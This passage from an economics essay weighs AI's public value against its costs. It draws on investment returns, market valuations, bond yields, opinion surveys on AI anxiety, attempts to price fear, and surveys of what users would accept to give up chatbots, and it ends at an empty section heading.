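Profits can also greatly understate public value. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) compared growth in productivity with the extra profits it brought, and estimated that American companies kept only 3.7% of the value of their innovations. A company that finds a cheaper way to make something can charge almost the old price and keep part of the saving until rivals copy the method and the price falls. In one version of the estimate, innovators start with about 7% of the gain and their share shrinks by about a fifth each year, so they keep only 2.2% over the life of an innovation.

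If AI follows this pattern, its investors could lose everything while the public gains a great deal. But multiplying AI companies' profits by 27 would not give a reliable estimate of AI's public benefit. Nordhaus measured an average for the whole economy, including gains from ideas that nobody owned, and the share of gains that innovators keep probably varies widely between technologies. He also left out harm to bystanders. Several leading AI companies have made losses, and multiplying a loss can't measure a benefit. His finding undermines the argument that AI must be a failure if its investors do badly, but it doesn't show that AI is a success.

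### What share prices contain

A share price reflects the profits that investors expect a company to pay its owners, reduced for delay and risk. Wachter and Wachter work backwards from prices to expected growth with a standard formula:

dividends ÷ price = required return − growth rate of dividends

In May 2026 the S&P 500's annual dividends were 1.06% of its price. If investors require a return of 8% a year after inflation, prices make sense only if dividends grow by about 7% a year indefinitely, several times as fast as the American economy usually grows. If they require only 5%, growth of 4% is enough. The price alone does not show which return investors require, but the BIS finds that investors in the largest American companies have accepted much less compensation for risk since the pandemic. Companies also buy back their own shares, which makes dividends per share grow faster than total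 profits. High prices may therefore reflect less optimism about AI than the 7% suggests.

Some events also move prices without changing what AI can do. On 5 November chip shares fell by as much as 11% because investors thought the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections could slow data-centre construction, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). UBS analysts estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the data-centre capacity they expected the United States to add in 2028. If residents stop a planned site for good reasons, the public may gain even though shareholders lose. Part of Nvidia's fall in December likewise followed senators' questions about how its chips had reached China.

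### Booms and crashes without foolish investors

A bubble is a rise in prices above what an asset's expected future earnings justify. Luboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi showed in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009) that sensible investors could produce a boom that ends in a crash, so that pattern alone does not prove there was a bubble.

Their argument begins with the fact that uncertainty about growth can raise a share's price. If investors require a 10% return on a share that will pay a $1 dividend next year, and everyone knows that the dividend will grow by 5% a year, the formula above gives a price of $20. If growth is instead equally likely to be 2% or 8%, the share is worth $12.50 in the bad case and $50 in the good one, an expected value of $31.25. Average growth is still 5%, but the good case adds more to the value than the bad case takes away.

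While a new technology is small, investors can protect themselves by owning many other things. If it spreads through the economy, its risks affect nearly everything they own, so diversification no longer helps and they require a higher return. At 12%, the same two cases are worth $10 and $25, an average of $17.50. The price has fallen by 44% even though nobody has become more pessimistic about growth. Pástor and Veronesi found price patterns consistent with this in early American railways and in the internet boom.

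On this account, a crash can happen because a technology is succeeding. Such a crash should also lower share prices outside the technology sector, because investors require a higher return on everything. But when the market fell on 4 December 2026, more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026), and the losses were concentrated in AI companies. That pattern fits better with ordinary disappointment about those companies' profits, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

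The economist Eugene Fama has long argued that nobody can reliably identify a bubble in advance. In *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You tested this on American industries between 1926 and 2014. They found 40 cases in which an industry's shares had at least doubled within two years and beaten the market by a wide margin. The shares then crashed in 21 of those cases, with a crash defined as a fall of at least 40% within the next two years.

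Fama was right about average returns, which were not unusually low after the rise. But the risk of a crash was far higher than normal, reaching about 80% for industries that had risen by 150%. A crash was also more likely when prices were accelerating rapidly, volatility was high and companies were issuing many new shares. Even investors who knew this would have found it hard to sell in time, because in the cases that ended in a crash, prices rose by about another 30% on average before they peaked.

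Official warnings have the same difficulty with timing. The International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2025* described valuations as stretched and cited model estimates that prices of risky assets were well above fundamentals. The S&P 500 was then at about 6,640. It set a record almost a year later, and even after the falls of autumn 2026 it closed at 7,297 on 4 December. The IMF may still prove right, because a warning that prices are too high does not specify when they will fall. But the warning was about asset prices, and AI could be very useful even if those assets are overpriced.

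### What a bust would leave behind

A fall in share prices leaves data centres intact. On 5 November the companies in the Nasdaq 100 were on course to lose more than $2 trillion in market value, but they still owned the same buildings and chips the next day. People who sold at the top kept their gains at the expense of those who bought from them. The public loses when a boom has used resources badly or when the crash stops other useful activity.

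Some economists think that booms are worth these costs. Carlota Perez argues in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) that new technologies go through a frenzy, in which financiers fund far more infrastructure than cautious investors would, and then a crash, after which society spends decades learning to use the infrastructure. William Janeway, an economist and venture capitalist, makes a similar case in *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy* (2012). He adds that a bubble is more likely to be productive if the money goes into something with lasting uses, and less harmful if the losses fall on shareholders rather than banks.

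AI met the second condition better a few years ago, when the hyperscalers were paying in cash. In *Leveraged Bubbles* (2015), Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor examined asset price booms in 17 countries over about 140 years and found that crashes did much more lasting damage when credit had fuelled the boom. The BIS reports that specialist lending funds have quadrupled their loans to AI and information technology companies in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios. Banks and insurers have lent to or invested in these funds, often in ways that are hard to trace. If AI borrowers defaulted, small companies with no connection to AI might find it harder to get a loan. In April 2026 The New Arab reported the IMF's concern that the war in the Middle East could tighten funding markets and strain AI borrowers. By November the price of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents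 out AI chips, was at a record high.

American households now hold more of their wealth in shares than they did before the dot-com crash, so a large fall in share prices would probably cut consumer spending by more than it would have then. The BIS compares the AI boom with the canal and railway booms, the late 1920s and the dot-com years. In each of these booms, a real breakthrough attracted more capital than its commercial returns could justify, and each ended in a recession.

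Chips are also less durable than railway tracks and tunnels, which lasted for generations. If equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, as Wachter and Wachter assume, only 24% is left after five years, compared with 70% at the 7% a year they use for other kinds of capital. Buildings and power connections last much longer than chips, and so do methods and trained models, which other people can often copy cheaply. A bust would therefore leave something useful behind, but a large part of the money is going into the equipment that ages fastest, so the comparison with railways makes AI investment look better than it is. To justify the spending, what remains would also have to be worth more than whatever else the same money could have built.

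### A break-even calculation

Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, and Jonathan Wachter of Point72, an investment firm, estimated how productive AI would have to become for the spending to pay off. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech's Spending?* (2026) describes the spending, based on their paper, as a bet that AI productivity will roughly triple within a few years.

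They start from the rule that a company should keep adding capital until the last dollar only just earns its cost. They assume that investors in AI require a return of 15% a year and that equipment lasts about four years, so it loses 25% of its value each year. Each $100 of equipment therefore has to earn $40 a year after wages and other running costs. In their model, if the AI sector becomes *m* times as productive, the amount of capital worth having also grows *m*-fold, so they can infer *m* from the size of the build-out.

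In 2022, before the boom, the five hyperscalers spent $155 billion. If that was just enough to replace a quarter of their equipment, they owned $620 billion of it. Their actual and forecast spending from 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion, of which $1,090 billion is Wachter and Wachter's own estimate for 2027. This money has to replace a quarter of the original stock, expand the stock to *m* times its size, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years:

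2,452 = 620 × [0.25 + (*m* − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × *m*]

Solving this gives *m* ≈ 2.7. The AI sector would have to become 2.7 times as productive as it was before the boom for the spending to break even. The same calculation for individual companies gives values of *m* from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

The assumed life of a chip has a modest effect on *m*, which rises to about 3.0 if chips last three years and falls to about 2.3 if they last six.

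The five companies would own about $1,050 billion more equipment than before the boom. To earn 40% a year on it, they would need about $420 billion a year on top of what they earned before. OpenAI and Anthropic together were taking in about $118 billion a year in revenue in the autumn of 2026. These figures are not directly comparable, because the hyperscalers also use AI to sell advertising and software. Still, AI income would have to grow several times over to cover the cost.

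A 2.7-fold gain in such a small sector would make GDP about 5.4% larger by 2030, or about 0.8% a year of extra growth over seven years. About a fifth of that extra output would be needed to replace worn-out equipment. The gain would still be far larger than the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.7% over ten years. If he is right, most of the investment will lose money. Wachter and Wachter also consider further breakthroughs of the same size by 2030. One more would raise GDP by about 20%, and two more would raise it by about 58%.

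The calculation assumes that companies are not wasting their money and infers what they must believe about AI's productivity, so it is not evidence that AI will be that productive. If companies doubled their spending out of panic, the same equation would give a higher *m*. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge this and name a bubble and a race between rivals as the main reasons the implied productivity could be wrong. The 2.7 is best used as a prediction to check against later productivity data.

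### What bond yields imply

Interest rates could in principle show what investors expect from AI without anyone having to guess which companies will succeed. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, so faster expected growth should push up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. In the simplest models, an extra percentage point of expected growth raises the real rate by about one point. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish applied this to AI in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, and added that a high chance of human extinction would also raise real rates, since there is little point in saving for a future that may not come. A jump in real rates would therefore not show whether investors expected rapid growth or extinction.

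In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi measured how American bond yields moved around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks, including those on inflation-protected government bonds and corporate bonds. In a standard model, this means that investors either lowered their forecasts of consumption growth or came to think extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely. The finding counts against the view that markets were becoming steadily more confident of an AI-driven boom. However, it rests on few releases, and other news also moved yields in the weeks after each one.

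Yields have been much higher in 2026, but AI is not the obvious reason. Xinhua reports that the ten-year American government yield was 5.02% on 4 December. The BIS attributes the rise in long-term yields earlier in the year to inflation after the outbreak of war with Iran and to worries about government debt. In early December investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates within days. Yields and AI shares fell together on 4 December, as they would if investors had lowered their hopes for AI, but the Associated Press says yields fell because of a surprisingly weak jobs report published that morning.

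The effect of AI on interest rates may also be too small to see. Wachter and Wachter calculated the safe real rate that their scenarios would produce if the AI sector kept the share of the economy it reaches around 2030. With moderate risk aversion, the rate rises from 3.63% without AI to 3.81% if there are no further breakthroughs, and to 4.18% if there are two. The rise is small because people also save more when the future is more uncertain, which pushes rates back down. Faster growth would also make government debt easier to repay, which could lower the yield by another 0.2 to 0.4 points. In one BIS scenario, real rates end up lower than without AI, because displaced workers spend less and companies then see less reason to invest. Bond yields give some reason to doubt that investors in 2023 and 2024 were confidently expecting explosive growth, but yields can't be used to distinguish a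 modest success from a failure.

### The hype cycle

Many people describe AI's progress with the hype cycle, a curve that Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the consulting firm Gartner, introduced in 1995. In Gartner's version, a rush of publicity about a new technology raises expectations to a "peak of inflated expectations". Expectations then fall into a "trough of disillusionment" before climbing slowly to a plateau as people find out what the technology is good for. Gartner publishes new charts each year showing where it thinks each technology stands.

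Gartner's analysts place technologies on the curve by judgement, and its vertical axis has no units, so researchers who want to test the curve have to choose something to count, such as news stories or Gartner's own placements over time. In *Comparing Technological Hype Cycles* (2013), Harro van Lente, Charlotte Spitters and Alexander Peine compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors and found that the peaks and troughs differed considerably in shape and length.

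Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, reviewed Gartner's lists of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016 in *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). Of more than 200 technologies, over 50 appeared in only one year, and only a handful moved along the hype-cycle curve even roughly as expected. The Economist found more successes in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), but still estimated that only about a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through disappointment to wide use. Many others spread without a slump. Of those that did slump, about six in ten never recovered.

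The Economist's count suggests that a technology in the trough is more likely to stay there than to recover, although people who say that AI has entered the trough often mean it as reassurance, because the chart shows a rise next. Gartner may also have been wrong to put generative AI in the trough in the summer of 2025, since Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times what it had been a year earlier.

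## Opinion surveys: what public anxiety measures

AI anxiety is worry about AI's present or future effects, as people report it in surveys. Survey respondents lose nothing if they are wrong, unlike investors, who lose money when they misjudge AI. But surveys can pick up harms that don't reach investors, such as sleepless nights over a job that may disappear. Critics of AI can treat anxiety as a forecast, on the theory that so many worried people are probably right to expect harm. They can also count it as a harm in itself, because worry makes life worse whether or not the feared effects happen.

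### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

The AP-NORC Center interviewed 2,140 people between 24 and 28 September, using a panel chosen at random to represent the country. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. Of American adults, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it too slow, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Majorities in both parties were worried, though Labow reports a wide gap between Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%). Protecting workers and keeping AI under human control were each rated a high priority for the government by about eight in ten adults.

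Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports how 5,119 adults answered a similar question in February, this time with "not sure" as an option. Sixty-three percent said AI was moving too quickly, 19% said about right, 2% said too slowly and 16% were not sure. The "too quickly" share was almost the same as in the AP-NORC poll, so the "not sure" option seems to have drawn mostly people who would otherwise have called the pace right or too slow. The worried majority may therefore hold its view more firmly than everyone else does, although the two polls were seven months apart. In a May poll by The Economist and YouGov, the "too fast" share was higher, at 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

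CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI's development but not stop it. Most of them worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, yet they are also optimistic about scientific advances. In February, YouGov (2026) found that 54% of Americans thought companies were investing too much in AI, while 4% thought they were investing too little.

People who answer "too fast" could still believe that AI has done more good than harm so far. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) comes closer to measuring that balance. In that survey, 39% of adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, and 9% said it does more good than harm. The other 52% said it does equal amounts of each. Critics therefore outnumber supporters by more than four to one, but most Americans do not think AI does more harm than good.

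### How the question changes the answer

Pollsters have asked about jobs more often than almost any other AI topic, so their results can be compared. The table combines the February YouGov poll, a May poll by CBS News/YouGov (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults that McClain and Park (2026) analysed for Pew in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, and the Gallup survey. Gallup's figure for people who expect more jobs comes from Semafor.

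| Share of American adults who expect AI to lead to | Fewer jobs | More jobs | No real difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, February | 63% | 7% | 12% |
| CBS News/YouGov, May | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| McClain and Park, June | 71% | 5% | 10% |
| Gallup, 2026 | 79% | 6% | – |

The share expecting fewer jobs varies by 16 points, far more than sampling error would produce. In the CBS poll the three answers add up to 100%, so people who were unsure had to pick one, which may be why so many chose "more jobs". The time horizon matters less than one might expect, since Gallup found more people expecting losses over the next 10 years than Pew did over the next 20. In all four polls pessimists greatly outnumber optimists, but a difference of a few points between pollsters does not show whether the public is becoming more worried.

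Answers also depend on whether the question is about society or the respondent. In the February Pew survey, 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% expected a positive one. When asked about the effect on themselves, 31% expected a negative one and 23% a positive one. Similarly, in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Americans expected AI to cause job losses, but workers did not think their own jobs would disappear.

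These beliefs can all be true. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who expected fewer jobs would be right, and so would nine in ten of the workers who expected to keep theirs. But people know much more about their own lives than about the country. Their views on society partly repeat what they have read, so a thousand respondents who saw the same story about layoffs do not provide a thousand separate observations. Answers about personal effects are therefore more useful for estimating net public benefit, although they miss harm that people cannot trace to AI.

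Answers vary even more when surveys ask about particular uses. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 64% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in education and 27% expected the opposite, while opinion on health care was divided. When Pew asked about chatbots that people use themselves, 30% of all adults said these helped their productivity and 5% said they hurt it. Only about half of adults use chatbots, so roughly six in ten users reported that chatbots helped their productivity. Only 8% of all adults said chatbots helped their happiness, while 5% said they hurt it and 36% said they did neither.

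### Two surveys of 37 countries

Pew and Gallup each published a survey of 37 countries in September 2026, five days apart, and their findings seem to conflict. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) describes growing concern in some places. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults expressed positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of Gallup's 37 countries.

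The two surveys may have covered different countries, but their different questions probably explain much of the contrast. Pew asked whether AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, and what it would do to jobs. Gallup asked about positive and negative feelings in general. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) finds that excitement and nervousness are now nearly equal worldwide and that the same people often feel both.

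Polls about job losses cannot replace polls about distress, because people can expect AI to reduce the number of jobs and still be more excited than concerned about it. АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report on the Pew survey, gives the share of people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs as 76% in both South Korea and Australia, the joint highest. In South Korea, 54% also expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor, yet more people were mainly excited about AI in daily life than were mainly concerned. In Australia, 53% were mainly concerned.

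### Experts and the public

The Irish Times' *AI has an awful image problem* cites figures from Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 showing that 73% of AI experts expect the technology to have a positive effect on people's jobs, compared with 23% of the public. The same figures appear in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, a Pew report from April 2025, so the opinions probably date from 2024. Pew's question was about how people *do* their jobs, not whether they will have one. The gap was much smaller on the number of jobs, with 64% of the public and 39% of experts expecting fewer.

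Pew's experts were people who had written papers for or spoken at AI conferences. They knew more than most people about what AI can do, but not necessarily about labour markets. They were also more likely to expect AI to benefit them personally (76%, compared with 24% of the public). An expert who is optimistic about AI may have better information or may be generalising from her own financial prospects, and the survey results don't distinguish between these explanations.

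Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (2026) compares the company's own staff with American adults. In August, 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. Anthropic's staff are an extreme group, since people who doubt that AI will achieve much are unlikely to apply for jobs there. Still, the result suggests that the disagreement is mostly about the benefits people expect from AI rather than those it has already brought.

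### Worry as a forecast

If public worry is a useful forecast, it should be greater where people are more likely to be harmed. Differences between countries fit this pattern to some extent. Pessimism about jobs is more common in high-income countries than in middle-income ones, according to Southern's *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (2026). In Nigeria, 27% of people expected more jobs and 26% expected fewer. IMF researchers estimated in *Gen-AI: Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2024) that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 26% in low-income ones. But their estimate includes jobs that AI might improve as well as those it might replace, and rich countries differ from poor ones in many other ways.

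Within the United States, worry matches exposure less closely. In July 2023, Pew's *Which U.S. Workers Are More Exposed to AI on Their Jobs?* reported that 32% of workers in information and technology, a highly exposed industry, thought AI would help them more than hurt them, while 11% thought the opposite. These workers may have been overconfident, and opinion has since become more negative, but they were not especially afraid at the time. Using AI does not seem to affect worry much either. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) finds that half of Americans are worried about AI, as are 48% of daily users.

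Changes in opinion over time are also hard to explain by personal harm. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI affects their daily lives "a lot" was 21% in both April 2025 and March 2026, while the overall view of AI became more negative. McClain and Park report that the share more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, and was 52% again in 2026. Few people can have lost anything to ChatGPT by the summer of 2023, so those who became more concerned were responding almost entirely to news coverage and to seeing what it could do. Seeing what it could do may have been a good reason to update their expectations.

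The total has been steady since 2023, but concern has moved in opposite directions in different age groups. Among adults under 30, the share mainly concerned rose from 42% to 55%, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. Many young people blame AI for the weak job market they are entering, so their worry could reflect real experience. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) points to other possible causes of weak hiring, including remote work and employers' reluctance to train beginners, and says that AI job losses are far rarer than people think. If most of the weak hiring has other causes, young people could be right that their prospects are worse but mistaken about the reason.

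Party politics affects the answers too. In 2024, under a Democratic president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, under a Republican president, the figures were 61% for Republicans and 74% for Democrats. AI changed a great deal over that period, but those changes don't by themselves explain why the two parties moved in opposite directions.

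The experts' record is also mixed. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. American hospitals were still hiring radiologists in large numbers in 2025. Other experts underestimated AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a group of experts for the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Their average answer was about 9%, and AI systems did it in July 2025. It is too early to say whether experts or the public predict harm better, because nobody collected the public's forecasts in the same form and most polling questions concern the next 10 or 20 years. Pollsters could settle this sooner by asking people how likely they are to lose their own job within a year and then contacting them again.

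### Evidence that worry does harm

Fear of losing a job can do harm even when it is unfounded, and people who have this fear tend to have worse mental health. In *Perceived job insecurity, unemployment and depressive symptoms* (2016), Tae Jun Kim and Olaf von dem Knesebeck combined studies that followed workers over time. Workers who felt insecure in their jobs had about 29% higher odds of later depressive symptoms than workers who felt secure. For unemployment, the increase was about 19%. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, so this does not show that fearing unemployment is worse than being unemployed.

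Studies of automation find effects in the same direction, but smaller or less certain. In *Displaced or Depressed?* (2022), Sylvie Blasco, Julie Rochut and Bénédicte Rouland matched French workers in automatable jobs with similar workers in jobs that were harder to automate. Those in automatable jobs were 3 percentage points more likely to have a severe mental disorder, and fear of losing the job within a year seemed to explain part of the difference. Matching only removes differences that the survey recorded, so if automatable jobs are also duller or more tightly supervised, that could be the real cause.

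*County-level job automation risk and health* (2018), by Pankaj Patel and colleagues, found that a 10% increase in automation risk in American counties was associated with a 0.6 percentage point worsening in mental health, though counties with many automatable jobs also tend to be poorer. *Death by Robots?* (2022), by Rourke O'Brien, Elizabeth Bair and Atheendar Venkataramani, has a stronger design because it uses differences in how heavily local industries adopted robots. Each extra robot per 1,000 workers led to about 8 more deaths a year per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54. But those men lived in places where robots had already replaced people, so the deaths reflect lost work and income as well as fear.

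The best evidence on AI itself is more reassuring. In *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (2025), Osea Giuntella, Johannes König and Luca Stella followed German workers from 2000 to 2020. They compared people whose first occupation was highly exposed to AI with people whose first occupation was not, before and after AI began to spread. They found no significant average effect on life satisfaction, job satisfaction or mental health. When they used workers' own reports of how much AI they encountered, they found a small negative effect on life and job satisfaction. The results may differ because unhappy workers notice AI more, or because the occupational measure is too crude to detect the harm. The data also end before the release of ChatGPT and most of the public worry about AI.

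### Happyville

In *Trouble in Happyville* (1992), the economist Paul Portney asked what officials should do about a baseless fear. He imagined a town of 1,000 adults whose drinking water contains a natural substance that every resident thinks may be causing cancer. Ten of the world's best risk assessors have tested it and would stake their reputations on its being harmless. The town's director of environmental protection has explained this repeatedly and skilfully, but the residents distrust officials and are still frightened. Each would pay $1,000 a year for a system that removes the substance. Should the director install it?

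If the system cost $600,000 a year, it would pass the usual compensation test, because the residents value it at $1 million. Economists normally accept people's preferences without asking whether they have good reasons for them, as with buyers of bottled water. But the residents want the system because they want to avoid cancer, and it would not prevent any cases. The same $600,000 spent on road safety might save someone's life.

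One solution is to count only the part of the $1,000 that pays for peace of mind, which the residents would get, and leave out the part that pays for a nonexistent reduction in cancer risk. If each resident would pay $200 a year just to stop worrying, the benefit is $200,000 and the system fails the test.

AI differs from the water in Happyville in two important ways. The experts in Portney's story all agree that the water is safe, whereas more than a third of Pew's AI experts expected job losses. Officials in Happyville also know exactly what would end the fear, but nobody knows which AI policy would do that. A new law might reassure very few Americans, since 67% have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Still, the distrust that keeps Happyville's residents frightened is realistic.

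### Pricing a day of fear

American regulators routinely put a price on minor ailments such as headaches and coughs when they judge a pollution rule, but they almost never do this for fear. The legal scholar Matthew Adler argued in *Fear Assessment* (2004) that they should. He proposed to treat a day of fear like a day of headache. Analysts would predict how many fear-days a policy would prevent and multiply them by a standard price, which they would find by asking people what they would pay to avoid one. For a whole population, the yearly cost is

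cost of fear = number of people × fear-days per person × price of a fear-day

To apply this to AI, we can start with the 52% of American adults who are more concerned than excited, or about 140 million people. The poll does not show how many of them feel distressed or how often, and some may think about AI only when a pollster asks about it. The table therefore uses several invented values for both unknowns.

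| Yearly cost of AI anxiety, $ billion | $1 a day | $10 a day | $50 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 fear-days a year | 0.3 | 2.8 | 14 |
| 10 fear-days a year | 1.4 | 14 | 70 |
| 50 fear-days a year | 7 | 70 | 350 |

The largest figure for the annual cost of AI anxiety to the country is 1,250 times the smallest. The smallest is about $1 for each adult, and the largest is nearly half the hyperscalers' forecast capital expenditure for 2026. Even if everyone agreed on 10 days, the total would range from $1.4 billion to $70 billion, depending only on the price.

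Pricing life satisfaction instead does not solve the problem. In guidance from 2021, the British Treasury values a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction for one year, on a scale from 0 to 10, at about £13,000, or roughly $17,000. If worry about AI lowers the satisfaction of the same 140 million people by 0.05 points, the cost is about $119 billion a year, compared with about $24 billion if the drop is 0.01 points. A poll the size of AP-NORC's measures average life satisfaction to within roughly 0.1 points, so it could miss either effect.

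### Objections to counting fear

An analyst who includes fear among the costs of AI can count the same loss twice. A translator might pay $500 a year for insurance against losing her job to AI, partly to protect her income and partly to worry less. If the analyst includes the $500 in transition costs and then adds a cost for the days she spends afraid, the analyst counts her fear twice. Pricing her lost income and her fear separately would avoid this, but willingness-to-pay surveys rarely separate the two cleanly.

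Counting fear in a cost-benefit analysis also gives people a reason to create it. A group that wants to stop a data centre could make the project look worse in the analysis by frightening its neighbours, and an AI company could make its products look better by running reassuring adverts. Officials could partly guard against this by counting only distress that lasts for months or interferes with sleep or work. Leaving fear out entirely would also be a problem, because an agency that never has to count distress has little reason to avoid causing it.

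In *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (2022), Marta Golin and Christopher Rauh found that American workers who feared losing their jobs to robots or AI were more likely to plan to retrain or change occupation. Their fear is partly useful if those plans save them from a worse loss later. Other worry about AI replaces older worry, since a person who loses sleep over AI in 2026 might otherwise have lost it over trade or immigration. The harm from AI anxiety is only the distress people would not have felt in a world without AI, and a poll about AI alone cannot measure that.

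Anyone who subtracts the anxiety of people worried about AI should also add the pleasure of people who look forward to it, including the 37% of Americans who are equally concerned and excited. A calculation that includes only fear will always count against the technology. Fear may still be the larger of the two, since mainly concerned Americans outnumber mainly excited ones by almost six to one.

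None of these objections shows that AI anxiety is harmless. But there is so little evidence on how often people feel it that a reasonable analyst would list it as a real harm of unknown size and not base the overall assessment on it.

### What wellbeing researchers think

In February 2025 the World Wellbeing Panel, a group of researchers who study happiness and life satisfaction, considered the statement that advances in AI since 2000 "have, overall, improved human wellbeing." *Artificial intelligence and wellbeing* (Barrington-Leigh, Beatton and colleagues, 2025) reports all 26 answers. One member completely agreed, three agreed, five disagreed and 17 neither agreed nor disagreed.

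Members who agreed mostly cited medicine and productivity. Stephanié Rossouw gave the example of AI systems that have screened over a million people for tuberculosis in 24 African countries by reading chest X-rays. Daniel Benjamin, the only member who completely agreed, argued that AI has raised productivity and that higher output generally improves wellbeing. That is a reasonable presumption, but the panel was supposed to judge whether the higher output had improved wellbeing.

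Those who disagreed thought AI had mainly improved things that matter little to happiness. Paul Frijters wrote that consumer convenience is rather unimportant for wellbeing, and he noted that wellbeing has declined since 2010, while AI was coming into use. The timing is weak evidence because much else changed in those years, and he seemed to accept this by calling his answer a guess. Mariano Rojas worried that companies would sell chatbots to lonely people as a cure while profiting from their dependence. Gigi Foster counted anxiety itself as a harm, because constant predictions that machines will replace everyone cause stress.

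Many of the 17 in the middle said there was too little evidence. David Blanchflower wrote that there was little evidence either way, but Arthur Grimes thought AI's effects had been trivial so far because wellbeing depends mostly on relationships, health, living standards and freedom, none of which AI had materially changed.

A vote of 26 people is weak evidence, and the members were not all judging the same thing. The statement covered everything since 2000, so several of them blamed AI for social media's recommendation algorithms, which are older than chatbots and may well have done more harm. The answers are also almost two years old. Anthropic's August 2026 survey is more recent, but its questions were about what AI would be able to do, not whether it has improved anyone's life. On that question, Grimes's answer still fits Pew's survey a year later, in which about three-quarters of chatbot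 users said chatbots neither helped nor hurt their happiness.

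## Valuation surveys: what AI is worth to users, and what use by others costs

Most chatbot users pay nothing, so company revenue doesn't show what the product is worth to them, and opinion polls don't either. Economists can instead ask people for the smallest payment they would take to give it up, which is called their *willingness to accept*. In principle this equals their consumer surplus. As Nguyen explains in *What is generative AI worth?*, a subscriber who gives up a $20 chatbot also saves the $20, and she can take that into account when deciding how much to ask for.

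### From one question to $172 billion

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed 1,908 American users of generative AI in March 2026. They asked each person whether she would give up all AI tools for one month, starting the next morning, for a sum of money. Each person answered yes or no to a single offer, chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500.

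A single answer reveals little about one person, since someone who refuses $20 might want $21 or $2,000. But because chance decided who saw which offer, the groups are comparable, and the share who accept should rise with the amount. Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted a logit curve to the answers, an S-shaped curve that economists often use for yes-or-no choices:

share who accept an offer of *p* dollars = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α + β ln *p*))

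Here α and β are the two numbers that make the curve fit the answers best. The curve reaches 50% at the median, $11.48, so half of users would take that much or less. The mean is $124.50, calculated as the area under the matching curve of refusals from $0 to $500. This area gives the mean because a person who wants $30 refuses every amount below $30 and so adds 30 to the area, while a person who wants $300 adds 300.

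They then multiplied by the number of users and by 12 months. A separate survey had found that 56% of American adults used generative AI in late 2025, or 115.33 million people aged 18 to 64.

$124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 = $172.3 billion a year

That is a little over half of one percent of American GDP. For July 2025 the same calculation used a mean of $98 and 98.78 million users, and gave $116.2 billion. The increase of $56.1 billion has three parts:

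| Source of the increase | Calculation | $ billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Higher valuations by the original number of users | $26.50 × 98.78 million × 12 | 31.4 |
| New users at the original valuation | $98 × 16.55 million × 12 | 19.5 |
| Higher valuations by the new users | $26.50 × 16.55 million × 12 | 5.3 |

In July 2026 Nguyen updated the total to $183 billion, which implies more than 122 million users. The average valuation had fallen slightly since March, so all of the latest growth came from new users. Each survey had about 2,000 people, so the fall could easily be due to chance.

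### Who the total comes from

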